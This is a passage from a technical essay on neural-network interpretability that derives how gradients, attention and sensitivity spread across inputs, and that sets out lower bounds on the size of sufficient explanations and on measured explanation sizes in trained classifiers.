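If at least one path is open, the generic argument applies again. For a fixed pattern of units on and off, each partial derivative is a polynomial in the weights, because it sums the products of the weights along each open path. Step 3 therefore applies within the region of weights that share the pattern. Every first-layer unit receives every input, so if one input has an open path, all of them do. At a given input, the gradient of a random fully connected ReLU network is therefore almost surely either zero or without any zero entries. The toy network's gradients so far have been $(0,0)$, which is zero, and $(5,-2)$ and $(2,1)$, which have no zero entries.

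### How large the derivatives are in a random network

For a network with random weights, it is possible to work out the sizes of the derivatives as well. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{k} a_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x),$$

where the first-layer weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the standard bell curve. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the $w_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

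$$\nabla f(x) = W^\top v, \qquad v_k = a_k\,\sigma'(w_k\cdot x).$$

If $v$ were independent of $W$, each entry of $W^\top v$ would be Gaussian, because it would be a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. But $v$ contains the slopes of the hidden units, which depend on $W$.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, get around this by noticing that $v$ depends on $W$ only through $Wx$, the weighted sums that enter the hidden units. They split each row of $W$ into a part along $x$ and a part at right angles to $x$. Only the part along $x$ affects $Wx$. In a Gaussian matrix the two parts are independent, so fixing $v$ leaves the right-angled part as random as before. The gradient becomes

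$$\nabla f(x) = \alpha_1\,x + \alpha_2\,z_\perp,$$

where $z_\perp$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers with its component along $x$ removed.

Montanari and Wu use a scaling in which the inputs and the output are typically around 1 in size, so $\alpha_1$ is of order $1/n$ and $\alpha_2$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. A 28-by-28 image, the usual size in datasets of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so $\alpha_1$ is about 1/784 and $\alpha_2$ is about 1/28. The gradient looks almost like pure noise because the Gaussian term is much larger.

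The main step is the same at any depth. Later layers receive only the first layer's output, so they too depend on $W$ only through $Wx$. The vector $v$ becomes a longer product of weights and slopes, but once $v$ is fixed, the part of the gradient at right angles to $x$ is still Gaussian.

This gives the participation ratio, the effective count of inputs that carry the gradient. For Gaussian entries with standard deviation $s$, the average size is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$, and the average square is $s^2$. So

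$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{\left(n\,s\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)^2}{n\,s^2} = \frac{2n}{\pi}.$$

The scale $s$ cancels, and for 784 pixels the ratio is about 499. Around 92% of the entries have a magnitude of at least a tenth of $s$, and the five largest hold only about 2.4% of the total. A five-pixel explanation of this network would leave out nearly everything, because nothing in a random network makes one pixel more important than another. Training can change that, but we can only find out how much by measuring trained networks.

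Each of these derivatives is small, but small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Montanari and Wu wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a different answer. In their scaling, the gradient's length and the output's size are both around 1, while a 784-pixel image has a length of 28. Moving every pixel by about 1/28 in the direction that the gradient shows will lower the output can be enough to turn a positive output negative. They prove that such a step succeeds with probability approaching one as the network and its input grow, even though the step becomes negligible relative to the input.

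### Attention gives every visible token some influence

For one attention head, let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ and $q_i$ the query at position $i$. With key matrix $K$, value matrix $V$ and queries of length $d$, the head computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top K x_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,V x_j.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is a score, $a_{ij}$ an attention weight and $y_i$ the mixture of values. The middle formula is known as softmax.

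Now change the vector of one other token, $x_j$. This has two effects on $y_i$. It changes what token $j$ contributes to the mixture, at a rate of $a_{ij}V$. It also changes how much attention token $j$ attracts. As *Sessa* (2026) points out in a similar derivation, $x_j$ affects only its own score, $s_{ij}$, because the query comes from position $i$ and every other key comes from its own token. Softmax turns a change in that score into changes in all the attention weights:

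$$\frac{\partial a_{il}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij}) & \text{if } l = j,\\ -a_{il}\,a_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Token $j$ gains attention and every other token loses some. Multiplying these changes by the values $Vx_l$ and adding them up gives $a_{ij}(Vx_j - y_i)$. The score itself changes with $x_j$ at a rate of $q_i^\top K/\sqrt d$. Altogether,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = a_{ij}\left[\,V + (Vx_j - y_i)\,\frac{q_i^\top K}{\sqrt d}\,\right].$$

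*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives the derivative in the same two parts.

An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows both parts. Let $V$, $K$, $d$ and the query all equal 1, and let the three visible tokens have the values 2, 0 and 1. The query comes from the third token. The attention weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output is about 1.58. The derivative is $0.67 \times (1 + 2 - 1.58) \approx 0.95$ with respect to the first token and $0.09 \times (1 + 0 - 1.58) \approx -0.05$ with respect to the second. Raising the second token's value lowers the output because it shifts attention weight away from the other two tokens, which have higher values.

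An exponential is never zero, so every visible token has a positive attention weight. The terms in the bracket could still cancel, as they would in the example for a token whose value was exactly 1 below the output. With vectors, the second term is a matrix of rank one, so it can't cancel a $V$ of rank two or more. With such a $V$, every visible token has some effect on the output.

That effect is often tiny. The attention weights sum to one, so if a head spreads its attention evenly over $N$ tokens, each gets $1/N$. Even if the scores differ by up to 2, no weight exceeds $e^2/N$, which is 0.0074 for 1,000 tokens. For one token to get half of the attention when 999 others have equal scores, its score must be about 6.9 higher than theirs. With a million others, it must be about 13.8 higher. Trained heads can produce such gaps, so a few tokens can get most of a head's attention even when every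 token has some effect.

### Low sensitivity in Transformers

Stacking layers does not by itself remove the factor of $1/N$. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) builds on earlier results showing that, in a Transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one bit of an $n$-bit input changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. This bound looks too pessimistic, because it suggests that Transformers should struggle even with FIRST, the function that copies the first bit, but they learn it easily.

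Layer normalisation accounts for part of the difference. At each position, it subtracts the mean of the vector $u$'s entries from each entry and divides the result by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, the division magnifies small differences. With a variance of $10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, it magnifies them a thousandfold, so the small effect of flipping one bit can become large.

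Hahn and Rofin prove that this comes at a cost. If a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, as PARITY's does, then a Transformer can compute the function only with weights or magnification that also grow with the length. Such a solution is also brittle. Suppose a Transformer answers $1$ or $-1$, and the vectors inside it are more than 12 times as long as the network is deep. Change all its weights by a tiny random amount. On long enough inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least about

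$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n},$$

apart from a correction that becomes negligible as the vectors get longer. For PARITY this is 1, as large as the error from answering 0 every time. For FIRST it is $1/n$ and for MAJORITY roughly $1/\sqrt n$, and both go to zero. So weights that compute PARITY exist, but almost any small step away from them ruins the answer on long inputs.

Hahn and Rofin also trained Transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for PARITY became more brittle as the inputs got longer. Those for FIRST and MAJORITY were orders of magnitude less brittle, and their brittleness changed little with length. PARITY became easy when the model could write down a running answer after each bit, because each step then depended on only a few bits, and brittleness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

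Kövér and colleagues extended this work by studying how sensitivity varies from input to input, as well as its average. In their Transformers, an output of at least some margin $\xi$ counts as yes, and an output of at most $-\xi$ counts as no. Their results depend on $\varepsilon$.

If $\varepsilon$ is positive, magnification is bounded, and flipping one bit of an $N$-bit input changes the output by at most a constant divided by $N$. The answer changes only if the output moves by at least $2\xi$, and no single flip can move it that far when the input is long enough. Since a series of single flips can turn any input into any other of the same length, the Transformer gives the same answer for all of them. It therefore fails on long enough inputs for every function that isn't constant, including PARITY, FIRST and MAJORITY.

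With a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ and only two layers, the maximum magnification alone multiplies the theorem's bound by about ten billion, so the theorem has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length.

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, magnification has no ceiling, and the result concerns Transformers with random weights. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability one and for all sufficiently large $N$, such a Transformer has at least

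$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs on which no single flip changes the answer, where $D$ is the length of its internal vectors and $L$ is the number of layers. PARITY and FIRST have no such inputs, because every input to PARITY has $N$ bits that change the answer and every input to FIRST has one. Random weights therefore almost surely fail to compute either function on long enough inputs. The average sensitivity of FIRST is only 1, so a bound based on averages would have missed it. MAJORITY has an enormous number of insensitive inputs, namely all those that aren't close to a tie, and the theorem leaves it open. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute it do have volume.

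They rule out the possibility that this happens just because insensitive functions are common. A yes-or-no function chosen at random has, on average, only one input of zero sensitivity, and about 37% of such functions have none.

Here too, the theorem starts to apply only when inputs are long. For LLaMA 7B, which Hahn and Rofin cite as a typical model with $D = 4096$ and $L = 32$, the formula gives about $N^{59}$ insensitive inputs. That is more than the total number of $N$-bit inputs until $N$ passes 530. Kövér and colleagues trained Transformers on 100-bit inputs, and the models learned FIRST and MAJORITY perfectly but failed to learn PARITY.

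| Function | Hahn and Rofin: squared change after a tiny change in weights, long inputs | Kövér and colleagues: random weights, $\varepsilon = 0$, long inputs | Kövér and colleagues: trained on 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | At least about 1 | Ruled out | Not learned |
| FIRST | Bound goes to 0 | Ruled out | Learned |
| MAJORITY | Bound goes to 0 | Not ruled out | Learned |

Both papers study Transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for models like ChatGPT, in which each position can attend only to the input up to that point.

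These findings are compatible with the argument that almost every derivative is nonzero, because that argument concerns the network's numerical output, while sensitivity here concerns its yes-or-no answer. If flipping a bit moves the output from 2 to 1.998, the network has responded to the bit, but its answer is the same. A dense network's output depends on almost every input, though often only weakly on most of them.

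### How convolutional networks limit reach

Dense wiring makes units depend on almost every input, but units in networks with other wiring can depend on far fewer. A convolutional network, a common design for images, computes each unit from a small patch of the previous layer. With 3 by 3 patches, a unit in the first layer depends on 9 pixels. If no layer shrinks the image, a unit in the tenth layer depends on a square of 21 by 21, or 441 pixels, which is less than 1% of a 50,176-pixel image. The unit's derivative with respect to any pixel outside that square is zero whatever the weights are, because no path connects them.

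The limit applies to units inside the network, but not necessarily to its final answer. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study random convolutional networks that end in one fully connected layer, which combines all the patches. They show that, as the image grows, the largest entry of the output's gradient shrinks towards zero while the length of the whole gradient stays above a fixed value, so the gradient must spread over more and more pixels. Many small changes to an image can then add up to a different answer, as in fully connected networks.

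## How a Jacobian sets a minimum number of influential inputs

If no entry of the gradient is zero, the output responds to every input, but an accurate explanation can still leave out inputs with small effects. How many it can leave out depends on how evenly the gradient is spread across the inputs, how quickly it changes and how much error is acceptable. Most of the bounds take only a few lines of algebra to prove.

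### A lower bound on gradient coverage

Suppose the absolute values of a gradient's $n$ entries sum to $A$, and no entry is larger than $L$ in size. Choose a threshold $\tau$ below $L$, and let $k$ be the number of entries larger than $\tau$. Those $k$ entries contribute at most $kL$ to the sum, and the other $n-k$ contribute at most $(n-k)\tau$. So

$$A \le kL + (n-k)\tau, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k \ge \frac{A-n\tau}{L-\tau}.$$

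The gradient coverage at $\tau$ is therefore at least this large. The proof is elementary and applies to any list of numbers.

If a gradient has 1,000 entries whose absolute values sum to 100, with none above 1, the bound for a threshold of 0.05 is $(100-50)/0.95 \approx 52.6$, so at least 53 entries reach the threshold. These figures can't guarantee a higher minimum, because a gradient with 53 entries of 1 and 947 entries of about 0.0496 matches all of them.

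The bound is uninformative once the threshold reaches the average entry, which is 0.1 here, because all 1,000 entries could be exactly that size. As the threshold falls towards zero, the bound rises towards $A/L = 100$. The participation ratio is also at least $A/L$, because the squares of the entries sum to at most $LA$.

The true count can be much higher than the bound. For example, suppose a gradient is Gaussian, like that of a random network, with 10,000 entries and a Euclidean length of 1. A typical entry has a size of about 0.01, the absolute values sum to about 80, and the largest is about 0.04. At a threshold of 0.001, the bound guarantees that roughly 1,800 entries reach the threshold, but about 9,200 do. The bound is mainly useful when only the sum and the maximum are known, because anyone who has the whole gradient can count the entries directly.

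### From slopes to actual changes

A large slope doesn't guarantee a large change in the output. In the toy network, the slope with respect to $x_2$ at $(2,1)$ is $-2$, but the output is still 8 after raising $x_2$ by 3, because the second hidden unit switches off as $x_2$ increases.

To guarantee a change, we need a limit on how fast the slope can vary. Suppose the second derivative along each coordinate is at most $\beta$ in size. Let $g_i$ be the $i$th entry of the gradient, and move coordinate $i$ a distance $t$ in the direction that raises the output. The slope starts at $|g_i|$ and can fall by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, so the output rises by at least

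$$|g_i|\,t - \frac{\beta t^2}{2}.$$

This is largest at $t = |g_i|/\beta$, where it equals $g_i^2/(2\beta)$. Moving the same distance the other way lowers the output by at least that amount. Both results hold as long as the second derivative stays within its limit along the whole move.

*Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for some sums of sine waves, choosing inputs by their average squared derivative keeps the worst possible set. One such sum is $\sin(x_1) + 0.1\sin(100x_2)$. At zero, the slope is 1 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$, but changing $x_2$ never moves the output by more than 0.1 from its value there. The guarantee ranks the two inputs correctly because it also uses the second derivative, which can reach 1 for the first wave and 1,000 for the second. The guaranteed change is at least 0.5 from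 $x_1$ and 0.05 from $x_2$.

In a ReLU network the slope jumps when a unit switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ works across a switch. Between switches the slopes are constant, and moving one input by $t$ changes the output by exactly $|g_i|t$. In the toy network, raising $x_2$ by 1 from $(2,1)$ is guaranteed to change the output by 2, but guaranteeing any change beyond that point requires further calculation.

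### Which inputs an accurate explanation must mention

A $k$-junta is a function that depends on at most $k$ of its inputs. A coordinate-local explanation that predicts the network's output $f(x)$ from $k$ inputs is a $k$-junta. Suppose the explanation $h$ is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on a box, meaning that $|f(x)-h(x)| \le \varepsilon$ whenever each coordinate of $x$ is within a given range.

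Suppose that changing coordinate $i$ alone, from one point in the box to another, changes $f$ by more than $2\varepsilon$. If $h$ ignored that coordinate, it would give the same value at both points. Both outputs of $f$ would have to lie within $\varepsilon$ of that value, so they could differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption. The explanation must therefore include every coordinate with such an effect. This proof doesn't require $f$ to have derivatives.

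With the gradient of 1,000 entries and $\beta = 1$, if a coordinate's entry exceeds 0.05, moving that coordinate by 0.05 changes the output by more than $0.05^2/2 = 0.00125$. An explanation accurate to within 0.000625 must therefore mention at least 53 inputs. This error limit is very strict. If all 1,000 inputs move by 0.05 in the directions that raise the output, the gradient predicts a change of 5, which is 8,000 times the permitted error.

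For other tolerances, the threshold to use in the counting bound is $\tau = 2\sqrt{\beta\varepsilon}$. On a box that extends at least 0.1 to each side of the starting point, the results are:

| Permitted error $\varepsilon$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Inputs the explanation must mention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | No minimum |
| 0.0016 | 0.08 | 22 |
| 0.000625 | 0.05 | 53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 82 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 99 |

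Even with a permitted error as small as 0.0025, the bound gives no minimum number of inputs. It is this weak because it accounts for changes to only one input at a time. The inputs that an explanation leaves out can also change together, and their effects can add up.

### Worst-case and average error

For a linear function, the combined effect is easy to calculate. Let $f(x) = g \cdot x$ on a box that extends a distance $r$ to each side of its centre, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that the explanation leaves out. Fix the other inputs. As the left-out inputs vary, the output covers an interval that reaches $r\sum_{i \in S}|g_i|$ to each side of its midpoint. The explanation gives a single value for the whole interval, so its worst error is at least

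$$r\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|.$$

Setting the left-out inputs to their central values achieves exactly this error.

This makes a large difference in the example with 1,000 inputs. Suppose the function is linear and $r = 0.05$. If the explanation includes $k$ inputs, they account for at most $k$ of the total of 100, so the worst error is at least $0.05(100-k)$. Keeping the error below 1, a fifth of the largest possible change from the centre, requires more than 80 inputs. Changing one input at a time gives no minimum number of inputs for an error that large. For a function with curvature, the same calculation needs a limit on how slopes respond when several inputs move together, because $\beta$ covers only one input at a time.

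Random changes partly cancel. If the left-out inputs vary independently and uniformly across the box, each has a variance of $r^2/3$, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt3}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2}.$$

For the Gaussian gradient with 10,000 entries and length 1, leaving out every input causes an error of about $80r$ in the worst case but only about $0.58r$ on average. If an error of $r$ is acceptable, an explanation must include about 8,700 inputs to stay within that limit in the worst case, but it needs none to stay within it on average.

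But that second explanation is useless because it gives the same prediction for every input. Its error looks small only because the output typically varies by just $0.58r$. Explaining 90% of the output's variance takes about the 4,450 largest entries. Random networks therefore lack short coordinate-local explanations by either standard, even though individual errors are usually small.

The standards differ more for the earlier gradient with one entry of 100 and a hundred entries of 1. An explanation that includes only the largest entry captures 99% of the variance but can miss half of the largest possible change.

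Zahm and colleagues show that, for functions in general, averaging the output over the left-out inputs gives the best prediction from the remaining inputs, as measured by average squared error. When the inputs are independent, the share of variance that this prediction misses is called the total Sobol' index of the left-out inputs. Real inputs are often dependent (neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, for example), and this dependence can make the average error larger or smaller than the formula with $r/\sqrt3$ predicts.

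In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) recommends measuring an explanation by its worst-case error in safety-critical uses, where it must hold for every input, and by its average error where it only has to be accurate on the whole. Rao measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, not by the number of inputs. By that measure, an average of many pixels is simple even though it depends on all of them.

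### A minimum number of directions

A Jacobian can also set a minimum on the number of directions an explanation must use. If $F(x) = G(Ax)$, where $A$ is a matrix with $r$ rows, then $G$ computes the outputs using only $r$ weighted sums of the inputs.

If a direction $v$ satisfies $Av = 0$, moving along $v$ changes none of the weighted sums, so the outputs stay the same. The Jacobian of $F$ therefore maps $v$ to zero at every input. These directions form a space of dimension at least $n-r$, so $r$ is at least the rank of the Jacobian at any point.

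The same directions $v$ work at every input, so if we stack the Jacobians from several inputs into one tall matrix, its rank still can't exceed $r$. This can give a stronger lower bound on $r$ than a single Jacobian does. The toy network's gradients $(5,-2)$ and $(2,1)$ each have rank one, but stacked they have rank two, so no formula based on a single weighted sum can reproduce the network exactly.

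An approximate formula can ignore directions with tiny slopes. To find these directions, Zahm and colleagues average $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. This extends the earlier averaged gradient matrix to several outputs. When the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, keeping the $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues gives an average squared error no larger than the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

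That result can show that a few directions are enough, but large remaining eigenvalues don't prove that more are needed. For example, a high-frequency, low-amplitude sine wave produces a large eigenvalue but hardly affects the output. For linear functions, the error equals the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, so the result gives the minimum number of directions needed.

An explanation could also combine the inputs nonlinearly before passing on a few numbers. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest number of intermediate values it can pass through when the steps before and after are piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network. The rank of the Jacobian at any one input is still a lower bound on the bottleneck rank, but the rank of the stacked Jacobians is not. The toy network has a bottleneck rank of one, because the single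 intermediate value can be the output itself.

Jacot proves that the bottleneck rank can be higher than the Jacobian's rank at every point. An example is a function that limits each of its two inputs to the range from $-1$ to 1, so that $(3, 0.5)$ becomes $(1, 0.5)$. If every input pair lies outside the square with those limits, every output lies on the square's edge and the Jacobian's rank is at most one. But the function needs two intermediate values, because a single continuous value must be equal at some pair of opposite points on the edge and so can't distinguish all the points there.

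Training may reduce the number of directions. Jacot shows that a penalty on large weights increasingly favours low-rank functions as fully connected networks get deeper. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) extends this to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

### Sufficient reasons for yes-or-no answers

For functions of bits, the counterpart of a short explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input bits that, when held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever the other bits are. A bit is sensitive at a given input if flipping it alone changes the output. Every sufficient reason for that input must include every sensitive bit, because flipping an omitted one would change the output while the bits in the set stayed fixed. Every sufficient reason is therefore at least as large as the function's sensitivity at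 that input, which is the number of sensitive bits.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove the converse of this argument in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. If changing one input alone can never change the answer, the other inputs together form a sufficient reason. Sensitivity therefore counts exactly the inputs that every sufficient reason must include. *ExplAIner* (2026), a language for querying classifiers, calls these inputs necessary features.

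Even so, sensitivity can be a poor guide to the size of the smallest sufficient reason. With 101 bits, AND and MAJORITY both have inputs where the sensitivity is zero:

- **AND at all zeros.** Fixing any one zero guarantees that the output stays at 0. One bit is enough.
- **MAJORITY at all ones.** If only 50 ones are fixed, the other 51 bits could all become zeros and win. An explanation needs 51 bits.

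Huang and colleagues give a small example of the same effect. With three voting bits, all equal to one, any two form a sufficient reason. No bit is in all three pairs, so none is necessary, but every explanation still needs two bits.

Flipping several bits at once can improve the minimum. In *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, Buhrman and de Wolf (2000) call a set of bits a sensitive block if flipping them together changes the output. The block sensitivity at an input is the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks. A sufficient reason must include at least one bit from each of these blocks, so its size is at least the block sensitivity. Block sensitivity is never smaller than sensitivity.

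For MAJORITY at all ones, however, every sensitive block has at least 51 of the 101 bits, so no two can be disjoint. The improved minimum is therefore 1, still far below 51.

Buhrman and de Wolf also present a proof by Nisan that limits the size from above. Choose as many non-overlapping sensitive blocks as possible, and make each as small as possible. Fixing all the bits in those blocks gives a sufficient reason, because any remaining way to change the output would provide another block. To limit the size of a block, flip all of it. Flipping any one of its bits back must then restore the original output, since otherwise a smaller block would have worked. All the block's bits are therefore sensitive at that new input. So the smallest sufficient reason has at most

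$$\text{block sensitivity at this input} \times \text{highest sensitivity at any input}$$

bits. For MAJORITY this is $1 \times 51$, which is exactly right. For AND at all zeros it is $1 \times 101$, although one bit is enough. In both cases the sensitivity is 0 and the block sensitivity is 1, so neither measure can tell a very short explanation from a long one.

When a classifier has several yes-or-no outputs, explaining all of them can take more input bits than explaining any one. If five outputs each copy a different input bit, explaining one takes one bit and explaining them all takes five. *A Theorem on Sensitivity and Applications in Private Computation* (Gál and Rosén, 2002) bounds this increase. If each output is sensitive to at most $k$ bits at any input, and the outputs together take $D$ different combinations of values, the whole function is sensitive to at most $4k(\log_2 D +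 2)$ bits.

### Allowing a small chance of error

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) relax the strict requirement that the answer stay the same for every possible setting of the other input bits. They set those bits at random and require the answer to stay the same with at least a given probability.

For MAJORITY at all ones, this makes explanations much shorter. After 21 ones are fixed, the other 80 bits need to supply only 30 more, and they do so more than 99% of the time. For PARITY it makes no difference. If even one bit is random, the answer changes half the time. The results for 101 bits are:

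| Function and input | Sensitivity | Block sensitivity | Smallest sufficient reason | Bits needed for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY, any input | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| AND, all ones | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| AND, all zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MAJORITY, all ones | 0 | 1 | 51 | 21 |

The value for AND is zero because a random input is almost never all ones, so the output hardly depends on any particular bit. An explanation that mentions no inputs can therefore meet the standard, as it can with average error for real-valued outputs.

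### How large sufficient reasons are in trained networks

If the other pixels could take any value, the possible images would include some unlike anything an image classifier normally receives. Researchers therefore often limit how much each pixel can change. Raising this limit can make the smallest sufficient reason larger but never smaller.

Reported sizes also depend on what "minimal" means. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between sets from which no input can be dropped and sets with the fewest possible inputs. Suppose the output is 1 if $x_1$ is 1, or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ both are. When all three are 1, the set $\{x_2,x_3\}$ is minimal in the first sense, because fixing both bits guarantees an output of 1 and fixing only one doesn't. It isn't minimal in the second sense, because fixing $x_1$ alone gives the same guarantee. Finding the smallest set is computationally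 hard, so most measurements use the first sense.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) measured sufficient reasons for a fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, allowing each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.05. An existing tool, VERIX+, found sets averaging 280 pixels, and running the paper's own method before VERIX+ lowered the average to 224, or 29% of the image. No pixel can be dropped from either kind of set, so the gap shows how far such a set can be from the smallest. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, VERIX+ alone found smaller sets, averaging 313 pixels compared with 333 for the combination.

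Their method uses the same worst-case calculation as the linear example. It finds a linear upper bound on how much the allowed changes could favour a competing answer, then adds up the largest possible contribution of each pixel it might leave out. If the total is too small to change the answer, it can leave out all those pixels at once. Testing pixels separately would not be safe, because two pixels that can't change the answer individually may change it together, like the bits in MAJORITY.

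Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) found much smaller sets in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*. They trained a digit classifier to output a small sufficient reason with each answer. When the other pixels could each change by up to 0.12, its sets averaged 1.42% of the image, about 11 pixels, and were sufficient for 99.3% of test images. SIS, an existing method, was applied to an ordinarily trained network and found sets averaging 2.35% of the image, which were sufficient for 98.1% of test images.

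The comparison with 224 pixels isn't fair, though. Bassan and colleagues tested their sets by searching for changes that would alter the answer, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Boumazouza and colleagues required such proof. They also excluded from their average the images on which no allowed change could alter the answer, where even the empty set is a sufficient reason.

The size of an explanation also depends on what replaces the left-out pixels. When Bassan and colleagues trained a network for random replacements, the sets of pixels it kept averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and preserved the answer 99.1% of the time. When they trained one for black replacements, the sets grew to 23.7% of the image. So a network can have five-pixel explanations if it is trained to produce them and they only have to withstand random changes, but these results don't show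 that an ordinary network has them.

Short explanations were less reliable on harder tasks. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the trained network's sets averaged 0.46% of the image but preserved its prediction on only 80.9% of test images. For film reviews, anchors, the kind of rule in the bank example, averaged 1.1% of the text. They preserved the network's prediction 89% of the time when random words replaced the rest of the text, but only 40% of the time when a blank token did. The network that Bassan and colleagues trained for random replacements gave explanations that preserved its prediction 96% of the time, but they included about half of the text.

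## Whether dependence on many inputs prevents decomposition into parts

A short list of inputs usually can't explain a dense network accurately. The stronger conclusion, that the network has no explanation in small parts at all, needs a separate argument. Written out, that argument has three premises:

1. The output depends on nearly all of the inputs.
2. A localized contribution depends on only a few inputs.
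3. An explanation is a manageable combination of localized contributions.

The numerical outputs of almost all dense networks do depend on every input, although most of the dependence may be weak. But it doesn't follow that decomposition into parts is impossible, because many contributions that each depend on a few inputs can together depend on all of them. If an explanation combines $m$ contributions and each depends on at most $c$ inputs, the result can depend on up to $mc$ inputs. For an image of 50,176 pixels and contributions of three pixels each, the explanation therefore needs at least 16,726 contributions. The premises don't determine whether that many can be manageable.

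The definition of a localized contribution is also too narrow because it excludes simple parts that depend on every input, such as one that computes an image's average brightness. If an explanation may use such parts, the number of inputs does not set a minimum for the number of parts.

### A regression with 10,000 terms

Merry and colleagues discuss a linear regression with 10,000 inputs:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \cdots + \beta_{10000}x_{10000}.$$

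If a linear model has 10,000 inputs and no coefficient is zero, its output depends on every input. The model still splits into 10,000 parts with one input each, and each part has a simple explanation: raising $x_i$ by one unit changes the output by $\beta_i$.

Merry and colleagues accept that this explains every part but deny that it explains the model, because it leaves out how the parts combine. They call the statement that all 10,000 contributions add up "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous", since it only repeats that the model is linear. A useful explanation would combine the inputs into meaningful groups, such as demographics and lab results, and then combine the groups. Ten thousand arbitrary inputs, such as those software generates automatically from raw data, may have no such groups.

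The paper's example is PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. The paper explains the model with 12 statements about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about how everything combines. The statement about age, for example, is that each extra year raises the risk by about 7–8%.

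This standard is reasonable, but it moves the obstacle from wide dependence to a lack of meaningful groups, and a model with many inputs may or may not have such groups. The standard also depends on what the reader wants to know. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience and a purpose, and for some purposes the regression is already clear. Each coefficient gives the predicted effect of changing one input. Someone who wants to know why one prediction was high can sort the 10,000 contributions by size. The answer is short if a few contributions dominate and long if they are all similar.

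### PARITY as a tree of gates

The regression is an easy case because its parts only need to be added up. PARITY isn't a sum of separate parts, and each of its sufficient reasons includes every input, but it can still be broken down into very small parts.

An XOR gate reads two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Seven of these gates can compute the parity of eight bits. Four gates each read a pair of bits, two more combine the four results, and a last gate combines the remaining two. For the input 10110100, the first four gates give 1, 0, 1 and 0, the next two give 1 and 1, and the last gives 0, because the input has an even number of ones. (The earlier convention, in which PARITY outputs 1 for an even number, only requires reversing the last gate's output.) Computing the parity of $n$ bits takes $n-1$ gates, because each gate turns two bits into one.

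For 1,000 bits, that makes 999 gates. The gates are identical, so one sentence can describe them all, whereas a list of 999 different parts would overwhelm most readers. The length of the description is therefore a better measure of whether an explanation is manageable than the number of parts.

### Every efficiently computable function has small parts

Poggio and Fraser (2024) state a far more general result in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse. Here, "efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A function of $d$ inputs, such as PARITY, is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions, each of which reads at most a fixed small number of inputs or earlier results, and if the number of these functions grows no faster than some fixed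 power of $d$.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) treat this statement as a conjecture and prove it in *Position*. Poggio (2025) gives a version for real-valued functions in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, where inputs and outputs must be rounded to a fixed number of bits. The proofs use the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each step depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, so the whole computation can be written as a circuit with one layer per time step, where each gate reads a few bits (typically at most three) from the previous layer. If the machine takes polynomially many steps, the circuit has polynomially many gates.

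The result is less surprising than it sounds, since the chips that run neural networks consist of logic gates with a few inputs each. It therefore applies to every network that a computer can run efficiently, including one with random weights. This means it doesn't help much with explanation, because we can't use it to tell which networks people can understand.

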